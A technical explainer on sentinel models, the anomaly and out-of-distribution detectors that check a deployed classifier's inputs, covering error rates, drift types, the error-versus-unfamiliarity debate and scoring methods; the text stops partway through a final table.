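# Sentinel models: anomaly detectors that guard the inputs of a deployed machine-learning model

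## What a sentinel model does and what it must detect

A sentinel model is a second model, or sometimes only a statistical test, that runs beside a deployed machine-learning model and checks its inputs. The deployed model, called the primary model, makes the predictions that people act on, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision. The sentinel compares each new input, or a run of recent inputs, with reference data, which is a sample of normal inputs. If the two don't match, it raises an alarm. An operator can then hold back the primary model's answer, pass the case to a person, or find out what has changed.

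An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the reference data. A distribution here is the pattern of which inputs occur and how often.

### Why the primary model gives no warning

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of categories. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of a program that has learned to sort fruit from vegetables and will label a cat as one or the other. Most neural-network classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers. These numbers add up to one across the known categories, which leaves no share for "none of these". The classifier picks the category with the largest number, and people often read that number as the model's confidence.

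A model's confidence sometimes falls when an input is strange, but not reliably. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, easily found images that no person could recognise but that image classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white noise that the network labelled a lion.

Those images came from a deliberate search, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem is built into a large family of networks. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually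 moves it into a region that stretches to infinity, where it stays. In that region one category's score grows faster than the others, so the gap widens without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a ceiling. It does mean that rejecting low-confidence answers can miss some inputs very far from the training data.

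Hospitals can face an everyday version of this problem. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) gave X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts to CheXnet, a widely used benchmark classifier for chest X-rays. It rejected none of them because it has no mechanism for rejecting an image. Such images can plausibly reach the model because staff label X-rays by hand. When a patient has had several body parts X-rayed, staff can mix up the labels and send a knee X-ray to the lung model. If the hospital uses the model to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first, a confident finding on a knee X-ray can delay the reading of a scan that shows a collapsed lung.

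To notice the trouble, the hospital can check the inputs immediately, but it can track the primary model's accuracy only when it has correct answers to compare with the model's predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that these answers are often unavailable while a system is running.

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) write in *RangeAD* that the detector is usually a separate model. They argue that a detector is needed because models behave unpredictably on corrupted or irrelevant data, the world changes after training, and designers tune models for the average case rather than the rare one. They also note that a separate detector takes extra computing time and that what it treats as normal may not match the range of inputs the primary model handles well. It can therefore flag inputs that the primary model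 would handle well and pass others that it would not. Their method avoids a separate model by computing the anomaly score from the primary model's neurons.

### Names and origins

"Sentinel model" is not a standard name. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger et al., 2019) uses "supervisor", and "safety cage" for a simple version. *Monitizer* (2024), a software tool for building and comparing such detectors, uses "runtime monitor". *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) uses "safety monitor" and lists "safety kernel", "safety manager", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" as alternatives. Other work calls it an anomaly detector or an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. For language models the common term is "guard model", meaning a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples to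 screen conversations.

These names overlap but are not exact synonyms. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor's purpose is to discard wrong predictions, which is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues use "safety monitor" for a system that also triggers the corrective action.

The idea is much older than deep learning. Khan and Madden trace it to a 1975 paper by Minter on "single-class classification", and credit Moya and colleagues with the term "one-class classification" in 1993. The typical problem was detecting faults in a machine. Engineers could record as much normal operation as they liked, but most possible faults had never happened, and nobody wanted to cause them just to collect data. So the classifier had to learn a boundary around the normal examples alone.

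The builder of a sentinel, like that of any anomaly detector, can estimate from normal data alone how often it will reject normal inputs, but needs at least some abnormal examples to estimate how often it will accept abnormal ones.

In 1994 Christopher Bishop applied the idea to guarding another model. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addresses the difficulty, in industrial applications, of showing that a trained network will stay reliable in routine use, and identifies novel inputs as an important source of errors. Using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines, Bishop measured how novel each input was and related this to the reliability of the network's output.

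The term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" first appeared in 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). The paper compares it with four neighbouring fields that had developed largely in isolation. Anomaly detection tends to treat an odd input as an error or a fraud, whereas novelty detection treats it as something to learn from. Outlier detection searches a complete dataset instead of judging new inputs as they arrive. Open-set recognition is the closest to OOD detection, because both require the classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs while still classifying familiar ones correctly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) compares deploying powerful models to running nuclear power plants or air traffic control, and proposes a wider role for anomaly detectors, in which they warn human operators and trigger a fail-safe.

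### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most sentinels assign each input a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual inputs. The operator chooses a threshold, and the sentinel raises an alarm for any input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more good ones.

Suppose a hospital's chest X-ray classifier receives 10,000 images a day, of which 10 are unsuitable. The unsuitable images might resemble those that Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) collected at their own institution for *FRODO*: side views of the chest, X-rays of heads, arms, legs and abdomens, and frontal chest images that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. The sentinel must stop these images before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) presents a free web tool for reading chest X-rays that runs this kind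 of check first, and compares the tool to a radiologist who should decline to diagnose an image from outside their speciality.

Suppose that on one day the hospital's sentinel flags 40 images, and 8 of them really are unsuitable.

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of unsuitable images that the sentinel flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags: 32 of 9,990, or about 0.3%.
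- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 8 of 40, or 20%.

All three figures depend on the threshold. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. The hospital's day contains 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 pairs of one unsuitable and one normal image. The AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the sentinel scores the unsuitable image higher, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

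Çallı and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.80 in detecting unsuitable images when they used the primary model's confidence as the score, and 0.99 with a method based on the network's internal activity. The second figure may overstate how well the method works. The normal images came from a public dataset and the unsuitable ones from the researchers' own institution, so the method could have detected differences between the two sources as well as differences in what the images showed.

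The original papers differ on which class they call "positive", so readers should check each paper's labels. Henriksson and colleagues call an anomaly positive, as the definitions above do. Khan and Madden call the normal class positive. In Wollek and colleagues' results, a "false positive" is an unsuitable image that the system let through.

### What the sentinel must catch

The inputs can go wrong slowly, all at once, or because somebody wants them to.

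Gradual drift builds up over weeks or years, as when a camera sensor ages or the population around a hospital grows older. Inputs look much the same from one day to the next, so a sentinel that compares each day only with the one before will miss the drift.

A sudden change can be permanent, as when a hospital replaces its scanner overnight, or it can last for one image. Ferreira and colleagues describe a driving system whose vision model has no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road.

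An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or written to make the model fail. For example, an attacker might paint black lines on a road so that a car's vision system reads them as a lane marking. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too, and so need their own detectors. Unlike fog or an ageing sensor, an attacker can also keep trying variations until one gets through.

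Researchers classify these threats differently. Naveed and colleagues treat malicious inputs as a kind of OOD data, along with noise, novel inputs and drifted data. Yang and colleagues class adversarial examples as covariate shift. Ferreira and colleagues treat them separately, and note that the literature has no agreed names for any of these threats.

Apart from its speed, a change also has a type, which depends on what exactly has moved. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The data that a model meets follow a joint distribution that splits in two ways:

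P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the answer. *Distribution Shift*, in the documentation for the data-checking library DataEval, uses these probabilities to define three types of drift.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a phone app that tells cats from dogs may be trained on daylight photographs, then receive pictures taken under lamps in winter. The correct labels haven't changed, but the training set held few pictures like these. Inputs can also come from a new category, which Yang and colleagues call semantic shift. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* with a cat-and-dog classifier that starts receiving pictures of rabbits. The app may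 classify a badly lit cat correctly, but it can't classify a rabbit correctly because its only labels are cat and dog.

**Label shift** occurs when P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a model might be trained on summer records to estimate from a patient's symptoms whether they have flu. In January, many more patients have flu, but it causes the same symptoms, so the model will tend to underestimate the probability that a patient has it.

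**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X). In the pure case, P(X) stays the same. Suppose a model predicts house prices from size, age and location. Ten years later, the same kinds of house are for sale in the same streets at twice the price, so the model's predictions are all wrong even though its inputs look normal.

A sentinel that receives only inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, because the inputs have not changed. Label shift normally does change the inputs, since more flu patients means more fevers in the data. DataEval cautions that real changes often mix all three types.

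### Single inputs and streams

A sentinel can judge inputs one at a time or many together, and a system that does only one of these will miss some kinds of anomalies.

Suppose 30% of the imagined hospital's chest X-rays normally come from patients over 70, and the share rises to 60% after a nearby hospital closes. Each X-ray from an older patient is ordinary, and the reference data contains many like it, so a sentinel that scores images one at a time has no basis for flagging any of them. But the mix of patients has changed substantially, and if the classifier is less accurate on older patients, its error rate will rise. The sentinel can detect the shift only by comparing many recent images with the reference data.

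Conversely, a test on the whole batch can miss individual anomalies. The hospital's 10 unsuitable images are 0.1% of the day's 10,000, too few to move most averages noticeably, so the test could find no change even though the lung model received an image of a knee. DataEval also warns that a large batch can dilute a handful of anomalies, and concludes that both kinds of check are necessary.

A sentinel can score a single image before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, so it can block that answer. A test on a stream of images has to wait until enough of them have accumulated, and by then people have already used many of the predictions.

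Software tends to handle these jobs separately. Seldon's *Alibi Detect*, a Python library for monitoring deployed models, has separate detectors for outliers, adversarial inputs and drift. When a deployment needs both to score individual inputs and to test batches, DataEval recommends training a detector for each on the same reference data.

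## Deciding what the sentinel should predict

Before choosing a method, the builder of a sentinel has to decide whether an alarm should mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the primary model is probably wrong about it, or that it matches a kind of harm someone has already described. These conditions often occur together, but detecting each one requires different training data, and a sentinel that detects one well can detect another badly.

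A sentinel that detects unfamiliar inputs needs only reference data, so it can be ready on the first day, without anyone labelling examples of trouble or waiting for the primary model to fail. It can also catch problems that nobody anticipated, like the knee X-ray in the lung model's queue. But it is subject to the mismatch that Hinkamp and colleagues describe. It may flag images from a new scanner that the primary model classifies well, and pass a typical-looking chest X-ray in which the model misses a tumour.

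An error predictor estimates how likely the primary model is to be wrong on each input, while related methods estimate an error rate for a whole stream. The direct way to build an error predictor is to run the primary model on inputs with known answers, mark each prediction right or wrong, and train a second model to predict those marks. Such a sentinel can catch mistakes on ordinary inputs and ignore harmless novelty, but it may miss types of failure that are absent from the marked examples. Different models make different mistakes, so the builder has to repeat the work when the primary model changes.

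A harm classifier, such as a guard model, learns from labelled examples of something the operator wants to stop. If someone asks a chatbot in ordinary words how to make a poison, and the chatbot answers accurately, neither an unfamiliarity score nor an error predictor would flag the exchange, because the request is familiar and the answer contains no error. A harm classifier can flag it if its training examples include such requests, but it may well miss a harm that nobody thought to label.

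In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured how much labels of this sort help by running 30 anomaly detection algorithms on 57 datasets. With labels for just 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled examples beat the best method that used no labels. Most ordinary classifiers needed labels for about 10% to do so. The test favoured labels, because the training and test anomalies came from the same datasets and so were probably of similar kinds.

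The same researchers also generated artificial anomalies of one type at a time. Labels helped when the anomalies formed clusters. For the other three types, most methods trained with labels did worse than the best method trained without them. Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples can represent a cluster, but not anomalies that each differ from normal data in their own way.

### The argument for judging a sentinel by errors

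For Guérin and colleagues, the purpose of a monitor settles the question: researchers should judge it by the wrong predictions it discards. They write f for the primary model and Ω(x) for the correct answer to input x, and define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope is the set of inputs it predicts correctly, and any input outside that set is "out-of-model-scope". A perfect monitor would flag every such input and nothing else. Two networks trained on the same data will usually have different scopes, so they need different monitors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would aim to flag the same inputs for both networks, because its target depends only on the data.

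They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. They brightened the test photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4 in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. The pictures don't become out-of-distribution at any obvious point in that series. It is much easier to settle whether the classifier is right about a labelled picture.

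They also argue that even with an agreed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the familiar inputs would not be exactly the ones the model predicts correctly. An OOD detector that works exactly as intended will therefore reject some correct predictions and let some errors through.

The two targets can differ widely. Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, which produces 1,000 of the next 10,000 chest X-rays. Those 1,000 images count as unfamiliar because the sentinel's reference data contains none from that scanner.

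| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Unfamiliar image | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Sentinel A is a perfect OOD detector and flags exactly the 1,000 unfamiliar images. Sentinel B is an imperfect error predictor and flags 600 images. The model's predictions are wrong for 360 of these (320 familiar and 40 unfamiliar) and right for the other 240 (180 familiar and 60 unfamiliar).

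| | Judged on unfamiliar images | Judged on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel A, detection rate | 100% | 20% |
| Sentinel A, precision | 100% | 10% |
| Sentinel B, detection rate | 10% | 72% |
| Sentinel B, precision | 17% | 60% |

Sentinel A misses 400 of the 500 errors, and nine in ten of its alarms interrupt a correct reading, yet it would get a perfect score on an OOD benchmark. Sentinel B would look close to useless on the same benchmark.

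The result depends heavily on how often the classifier is wrong on images from the new scanner. If it had been wrong on 900 of the 1,000 new images instead of 100, Sentinel A's alarms would have caught 900 of 1,300 errors, or 69%, with a precision of 90%.

### What the experiments found

Guérin and colleagues tested the argument on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

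One experiment began by simulating a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which was possible because the source of each image was known. The detector should do best on images from new categories, since the classifier always gets those wrong. Even then, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it missed those on familiar images. When the images were altered or adversarial, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many that the classifier had got right.

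These figures depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and real systems may see far fewer. A classifier that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. If the test also includes 10,000 images from new categories, the classifier gets all of those wrong, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 new-category images, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%.

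In a comparison of six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether the task was to catch the model's errors or to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A method called Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the internal activations that the training images produce, and flags any input whose activations fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not have the same lead in detecting OOD images, so someone choosing a monitor from OOD results could have passed it over.

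They also improved one monitor, Outside-the-Box, by fitting it without the training examples that the primary model gets wrong. Builders usually fit a monitor to all of the primary model's training data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study that adopts the same target, also points out that this supposedly safe data often contains misclassified samples. When Guérin and colleagues left those samples out, the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small but statistically clear across the 54 scenarios.

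Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also argue for judging detectors by the classifier's failures. They compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against one another. They scored each method by the error rate among the predictions it accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds. No published method beat the classifier's plain softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. OOD methods did best only when the new images were of an entirely different kind, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

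### The case for unfamiliarity

A predictor of errors can learn only from errors that someone has already seen, whereas an unfamiliarity score needs no examples of failure.

Examples of failure can be scarce. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. In robotics, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) calls it "practically infeasible" to list every way a robot can fail, and tests detectors that use no failure data. In simulation, the detectors' best balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, so random guessing would score about 50%.

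Training a detector on a few known failures can also make it worse at finding others. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one labelled type of anomaly. In a dataset of cellular radio spectrum misuse, training on one type of misuse raised the detection rate for that type and a similar one from almost zero to more than 93%, but cut it by more than 50% for two dissimilar types.

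The damage occurred when the labelled anomalies looked much like normal data. In one test on pictures of clothing, tops were the normal class and sneakers were added as the labelled anomaly. This raised the detection rate for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 0.8 or higher and left the rates for other categories fairly stable. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar bias. A detector with no labelled anomalies had an AUROC of 0.98 against all anomalies, while a classifier trained on a subset of them had an AUROC of 0.75.

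Those two studies concern anomaly detectors, not predictors of a model's errors, but the same thing could plausibly happen to an error predictor whose examples cover only some kinds of failure. Jaeger and colleagues tested an error predictor called ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability a classifier gives to the true category. On wildlife-camera photographs, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 14.3% with ConfidNet and 6.2% with softmax confidence. ConfidNet did better than softmax on one biomedical dataset, but it did not generalise reliably beyond the settings its designers had proposed it for.

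The reply is a stronger argument against training a sentinel on the primary model's errors than against judging it by them. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, all of which learned from the primary model's training data with no examples of unsafe inputs. A builder can therefore use an unfamiliarity score and still measure how many wrong predictions it stops.

Some evidence also suggests that what a detector learns about failure sometimes carries over to new situations. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as to pick up or place an object. The models that control these robots succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks and 30–60% of new ones, so treating every new task as a failure would stop many successful attempts. The detector is a small network that takes the control model's internal activations as input and is trained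 on both successful and failed attempts. In simulation, its average AUROC was 0.81 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. The best method based on distances between activations reached 0.74 on the new tasks. However, the distance methods also had access to failed attempts, so the comparison does not show how much worse a detector would perform without them.

### Predicting when a detector has missed a person

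An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image. If it misses a pedestrian, its output can look just like the output for an empty street. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents KGFP, a sentinel for this failure. It monitors YOLOv8, a widely used detector, only for missed people.

They first ran YOLOv8 on labelled photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They marked an image unsafe if any person in it lacked a matching box, and safe otherwise. A predicted box matches if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Missing other objects, such as a bird or a distant car, does not affect the label.

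KGFP then compares two descriptions of each image. One comes from YOLOv8's internal activations at three scales, for small, medium and large objects. The other comes from DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from images without labels. Several layers combine the two descriptions, and a pair of encoders then turns each one into a list of 64 numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training raises the score for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay fixed.

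Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, so if an input is so strange that neither description means much, the angle between them should be large and the sentinel should raise an alarm.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that KGFP would reject 5% of safe images, then measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images KGFP accepted. They compared KGFP with several OOD detectors, including KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and ViM, which measures how far an image's activations depart from the main patterns in the training data. They also tested all the methods on COCO-O, which contains unfamiliar styles and conditions, without changing the threshold.

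| People found in accepted images | COCO | COCO-O average | Sketches | Handmade objects | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentinel | 64.3% | 29.1% | 24.9% | 31.5% | 66.1% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 32.8% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 32.4% | 34.1% | 34.5% | 67.3% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% | 29.5% | 37.0% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the OOD detectors were little better than chance at telling safe images from unsafe ones, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55, while KGFP's was 0.93. Guérin and colleagues would predict this, because a person half hidden behind a car is a familiar sight but still easy to miss.

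The gap nearly disappeared on unfamiliar images. KGFP had the best average, but KNN beat it on sketches and handmade objects, and ViM beat it on sketches. YOLOv8 missed about two thirds of the people even in the COCO-O images that KGFP accepted.

The comparison is also uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because KGFP was trained on safe and unsafe labels and the OOD detectors only on safe images. A simpler network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's description reached 69.1% on COCO. Keeping KGFP's design but replacing the angle with an ordinary classification layer gave 83.7%, so the angle itself adds less than one percentage point. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining the labels with YOLOv8's own activations. KGFP also requires running a second large vision model on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay.

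### What speaks for each choice

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The OOD monitor checks four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares the runway detector's internal activations with those from its correct detections, so it needs no examples of errors.

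On the standard test images, the detector was wrong about 20% of the time. Each monitor caught errors in about 4% of all images, but the OOD monitor also needlessly rejected 15% of all images, while the out-of-model-scope monitor needlessly rejected 6.6%. So only about 21% of the OOD monitor's rejections were correct, hardly better than rejecting images at random, compared with about 38% for the other monitor.

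On corrupted images, the ranking of the two monitors reversed. Under the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, including those the detector got right. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the detector's own activations, which the noise also disturbs.

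An unfamiliarity score suits a new system with no record of failures, or one where conditions could change in ways nobody can list. It makes most sense when unfamiliar inputs usually make the primary model fail and false alarms cause little disruption. An error predictor is the better choice when the primary model makes many of its mistakes on ordinary inputs and the builder has enough labelled examples of those mistakes. A harm classifier is worth building when people can describe the harm and collect examples of it, especially if the primary model can cause that harm while working correctly.

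A builder can also combine monitors. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the input for unfamiliarity first, then checking the primary model's activations on whatever passes. They tested these two monitors with a third that checked the aircraft's position and angle against the intended limits. The three together caught about half of the errors on the standard images, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the false alarms still too frequent for safety-critical use.

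## Scoring a single input

The output of an error predictor or a harm classifier can serve directly as the anomaly score, but a sentinel for unfamiliar inputs needs another measure of strangeness. Most methods measure how badly a network reproduces the input, how improbable the input is under a model of normal data, how far it is from normal inputs in the primary model's internal representations, or how unsure the primary model is of its answer. The formulas below appear in many papers with the opposite sign.

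### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder E compresses an input x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild x from that list. The builder trains both on reference data until the rebuilt inputs closely match the originals. The anomaly score is the average squared difference across the input's d values, such as the pixels of an image:

s(x) = (1/d) ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

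The short list cannot hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the normal data. It should therefore do badly on an input that lacks them.

*Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for the DataEval library, trains an autoencoder on handwritten digits from 0 to 7 and tests it on 8s and 9s. The tutorial sets the threshold to accept 95% of the training images. The autoencoder flagged 27.4% of the 8s and 9s, and 7.3% of new images of the familiar digits. A variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed list, flagged 4.8% and 6.1%, respectively, slightly worse than flagging images at random. Both networks made only three passes through the training data, and variational autoencoders need many more, according to the tutorial.

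The test is hard because an 8 contains the same loops as a 0 or a 6. Every method in the tutorial had a detection rate above 80% on greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles.

A powerful network can also rebuild inputs it was not trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added noise to close-up pictures of textures and gave them to an image generator trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The generator often restored the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

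### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns to estimate p(x), the probability density of normal data at x. The score is −log p(x), so improbable inputs score high. For text, researchers usually report perplexity, a version of the same quantity.

Normalizing flows are popular for this because they compute the density exactly. A flow is a reversible network f that converts an input into an equally long list of numbers, z. Training adjusts f so that normal inputs come out looking like draws from a simple distribution p_Z, usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of the original input is then:

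log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this score can fail completely on images, although it looks like the most principled one. They trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and measured the density it gave to another. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

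| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |

In both cases, the model rated the foreign images as more probable than images like those it was trained on. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of just 0.064 for Glow on this pair. Reversing the score would not be a general solution, because when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it did not rate the CIFAR-10 images as more probable. They also found that two other kinds of generative model rated foreign images as more probable.

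Part of the explanation is that density and typicality differ in high dimensions. Suppose a model treats each of an image's 3,072 values as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is exactly 0, so a blank image gets the most normal score possible. But real draws are almost never blank, because their distance from the origin is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Smooth, simple images can also score as more normal for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work that found higher likelihoods for simpler images, measuring simplicity by how well an image compresses as a PNG file.

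*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of the many repairs researchers have tried. Some methods correct the likelihood for the image's complexity, some divide it by the likelihood under a second model, and some test whether the likelihood is typical of normal data rather than just high. Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what you measure. The blank image is very unusual in its distance from the origin, but the average of its values, 0, is typical.

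Their main criticism would apply even to a perfect density model. To decide whether an input is anomalous, one needs to compare how probable it is among anomalies with how probable it is among normal inputs:

p(x | anomalous) / p(x | normal)

A generative model of normal data supplies only the bottom half of the ratio. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the normal data exactly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data very badly, but it then ranks larger numbers as more anomalous. This is the best possible order here, and it raises the AUROC to about 0.92.

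A model can also be accurate about details that don't matter. Suppose the normal data contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that tracks breeds correctly will assign any one dog breed about 1/100 the probability of any one cat breed. This difference doesn't help a sentinel detect an anomaly such as a horse.

Likelihood works well on tabular data, however. Kim and colleagues compared a flow with 13 other anomaly detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best detector had 0.836. They attribute the difference from images to the tables having fewer dimensions, mostly under 100 columns, and to the columns being less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Likelihood is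 still a reasonable first choice for guarding a credit model that reads 30 columns, but a poor one for guarding a classifier of raw images.

### Distance in feature space

A neural-network classifier transforms its input layer by layer. The last layer before the category scores produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the information extracted from the input. A distance-based sentinel measures how far φ(x), the features of input x, lies from the features of the reference data.

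The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the normal data's own spread. To set it up, the builder:

1. runs the reference data through the network and records the features,
2. computes the average features μ_c of each category c,
3. computes the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around these averages and which features vary together.

The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest category average:

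s(x) = min over c of √[ (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ]

For example, a category might have two independent features, both with mean 0, whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. Their variances are 1 and 0.01, so Σ⁻¹ multiplies the square of the first feature by 1 and the square of the second by 100.

| Point | Plain distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | √(1 × 2²) = 2 |
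| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | √(100 × 0.5²) = 5 |

The point (0, 0.5) is four times nearer in Euclidean distance, but it is much more anomalous because the second feature varies very little, and 0.5 is five standard deviations from its mean.

The method assumes that each category's features form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, but real features often break this assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the score also depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so unfamiliar inputs with short vectors can pass as normal. In the paper's tests, scaling every vector to the same length before computing the averages and the covariance brought the features closer to the bell shape and improved detection in all cases.

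The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest example in the reference data. It assumes nothing about the shape of that data. The distance can be plain distance or cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors. In DataEval's digit test, with k = 10, the cosine version caught 37.0% of the 8s and 9s and the plain version caught 21.8%, each with about 5% false alarms.

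### Scores from the classifier's outputs

A classifier's last step converts its raw category scores z₁, …, z_K, called logits, into softmax probabilities. The simplest anomaly score uses the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

s(x) = 1 − max over k of [ exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

The energy score skips the conversion to probabilities:

s(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The two can disagree because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Suppose one image gets the logits 9, 2 and 1, and another gets 4, −3 and −4. The gaps are identical, so both images have an MSP of about 99.9%, but their energy scores are about −9 and −4. If normal images usually score near −9, the second image looks suspicious, because the network found little evidence for any category.

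### Access and cost

| Score | Needs from the primary model | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
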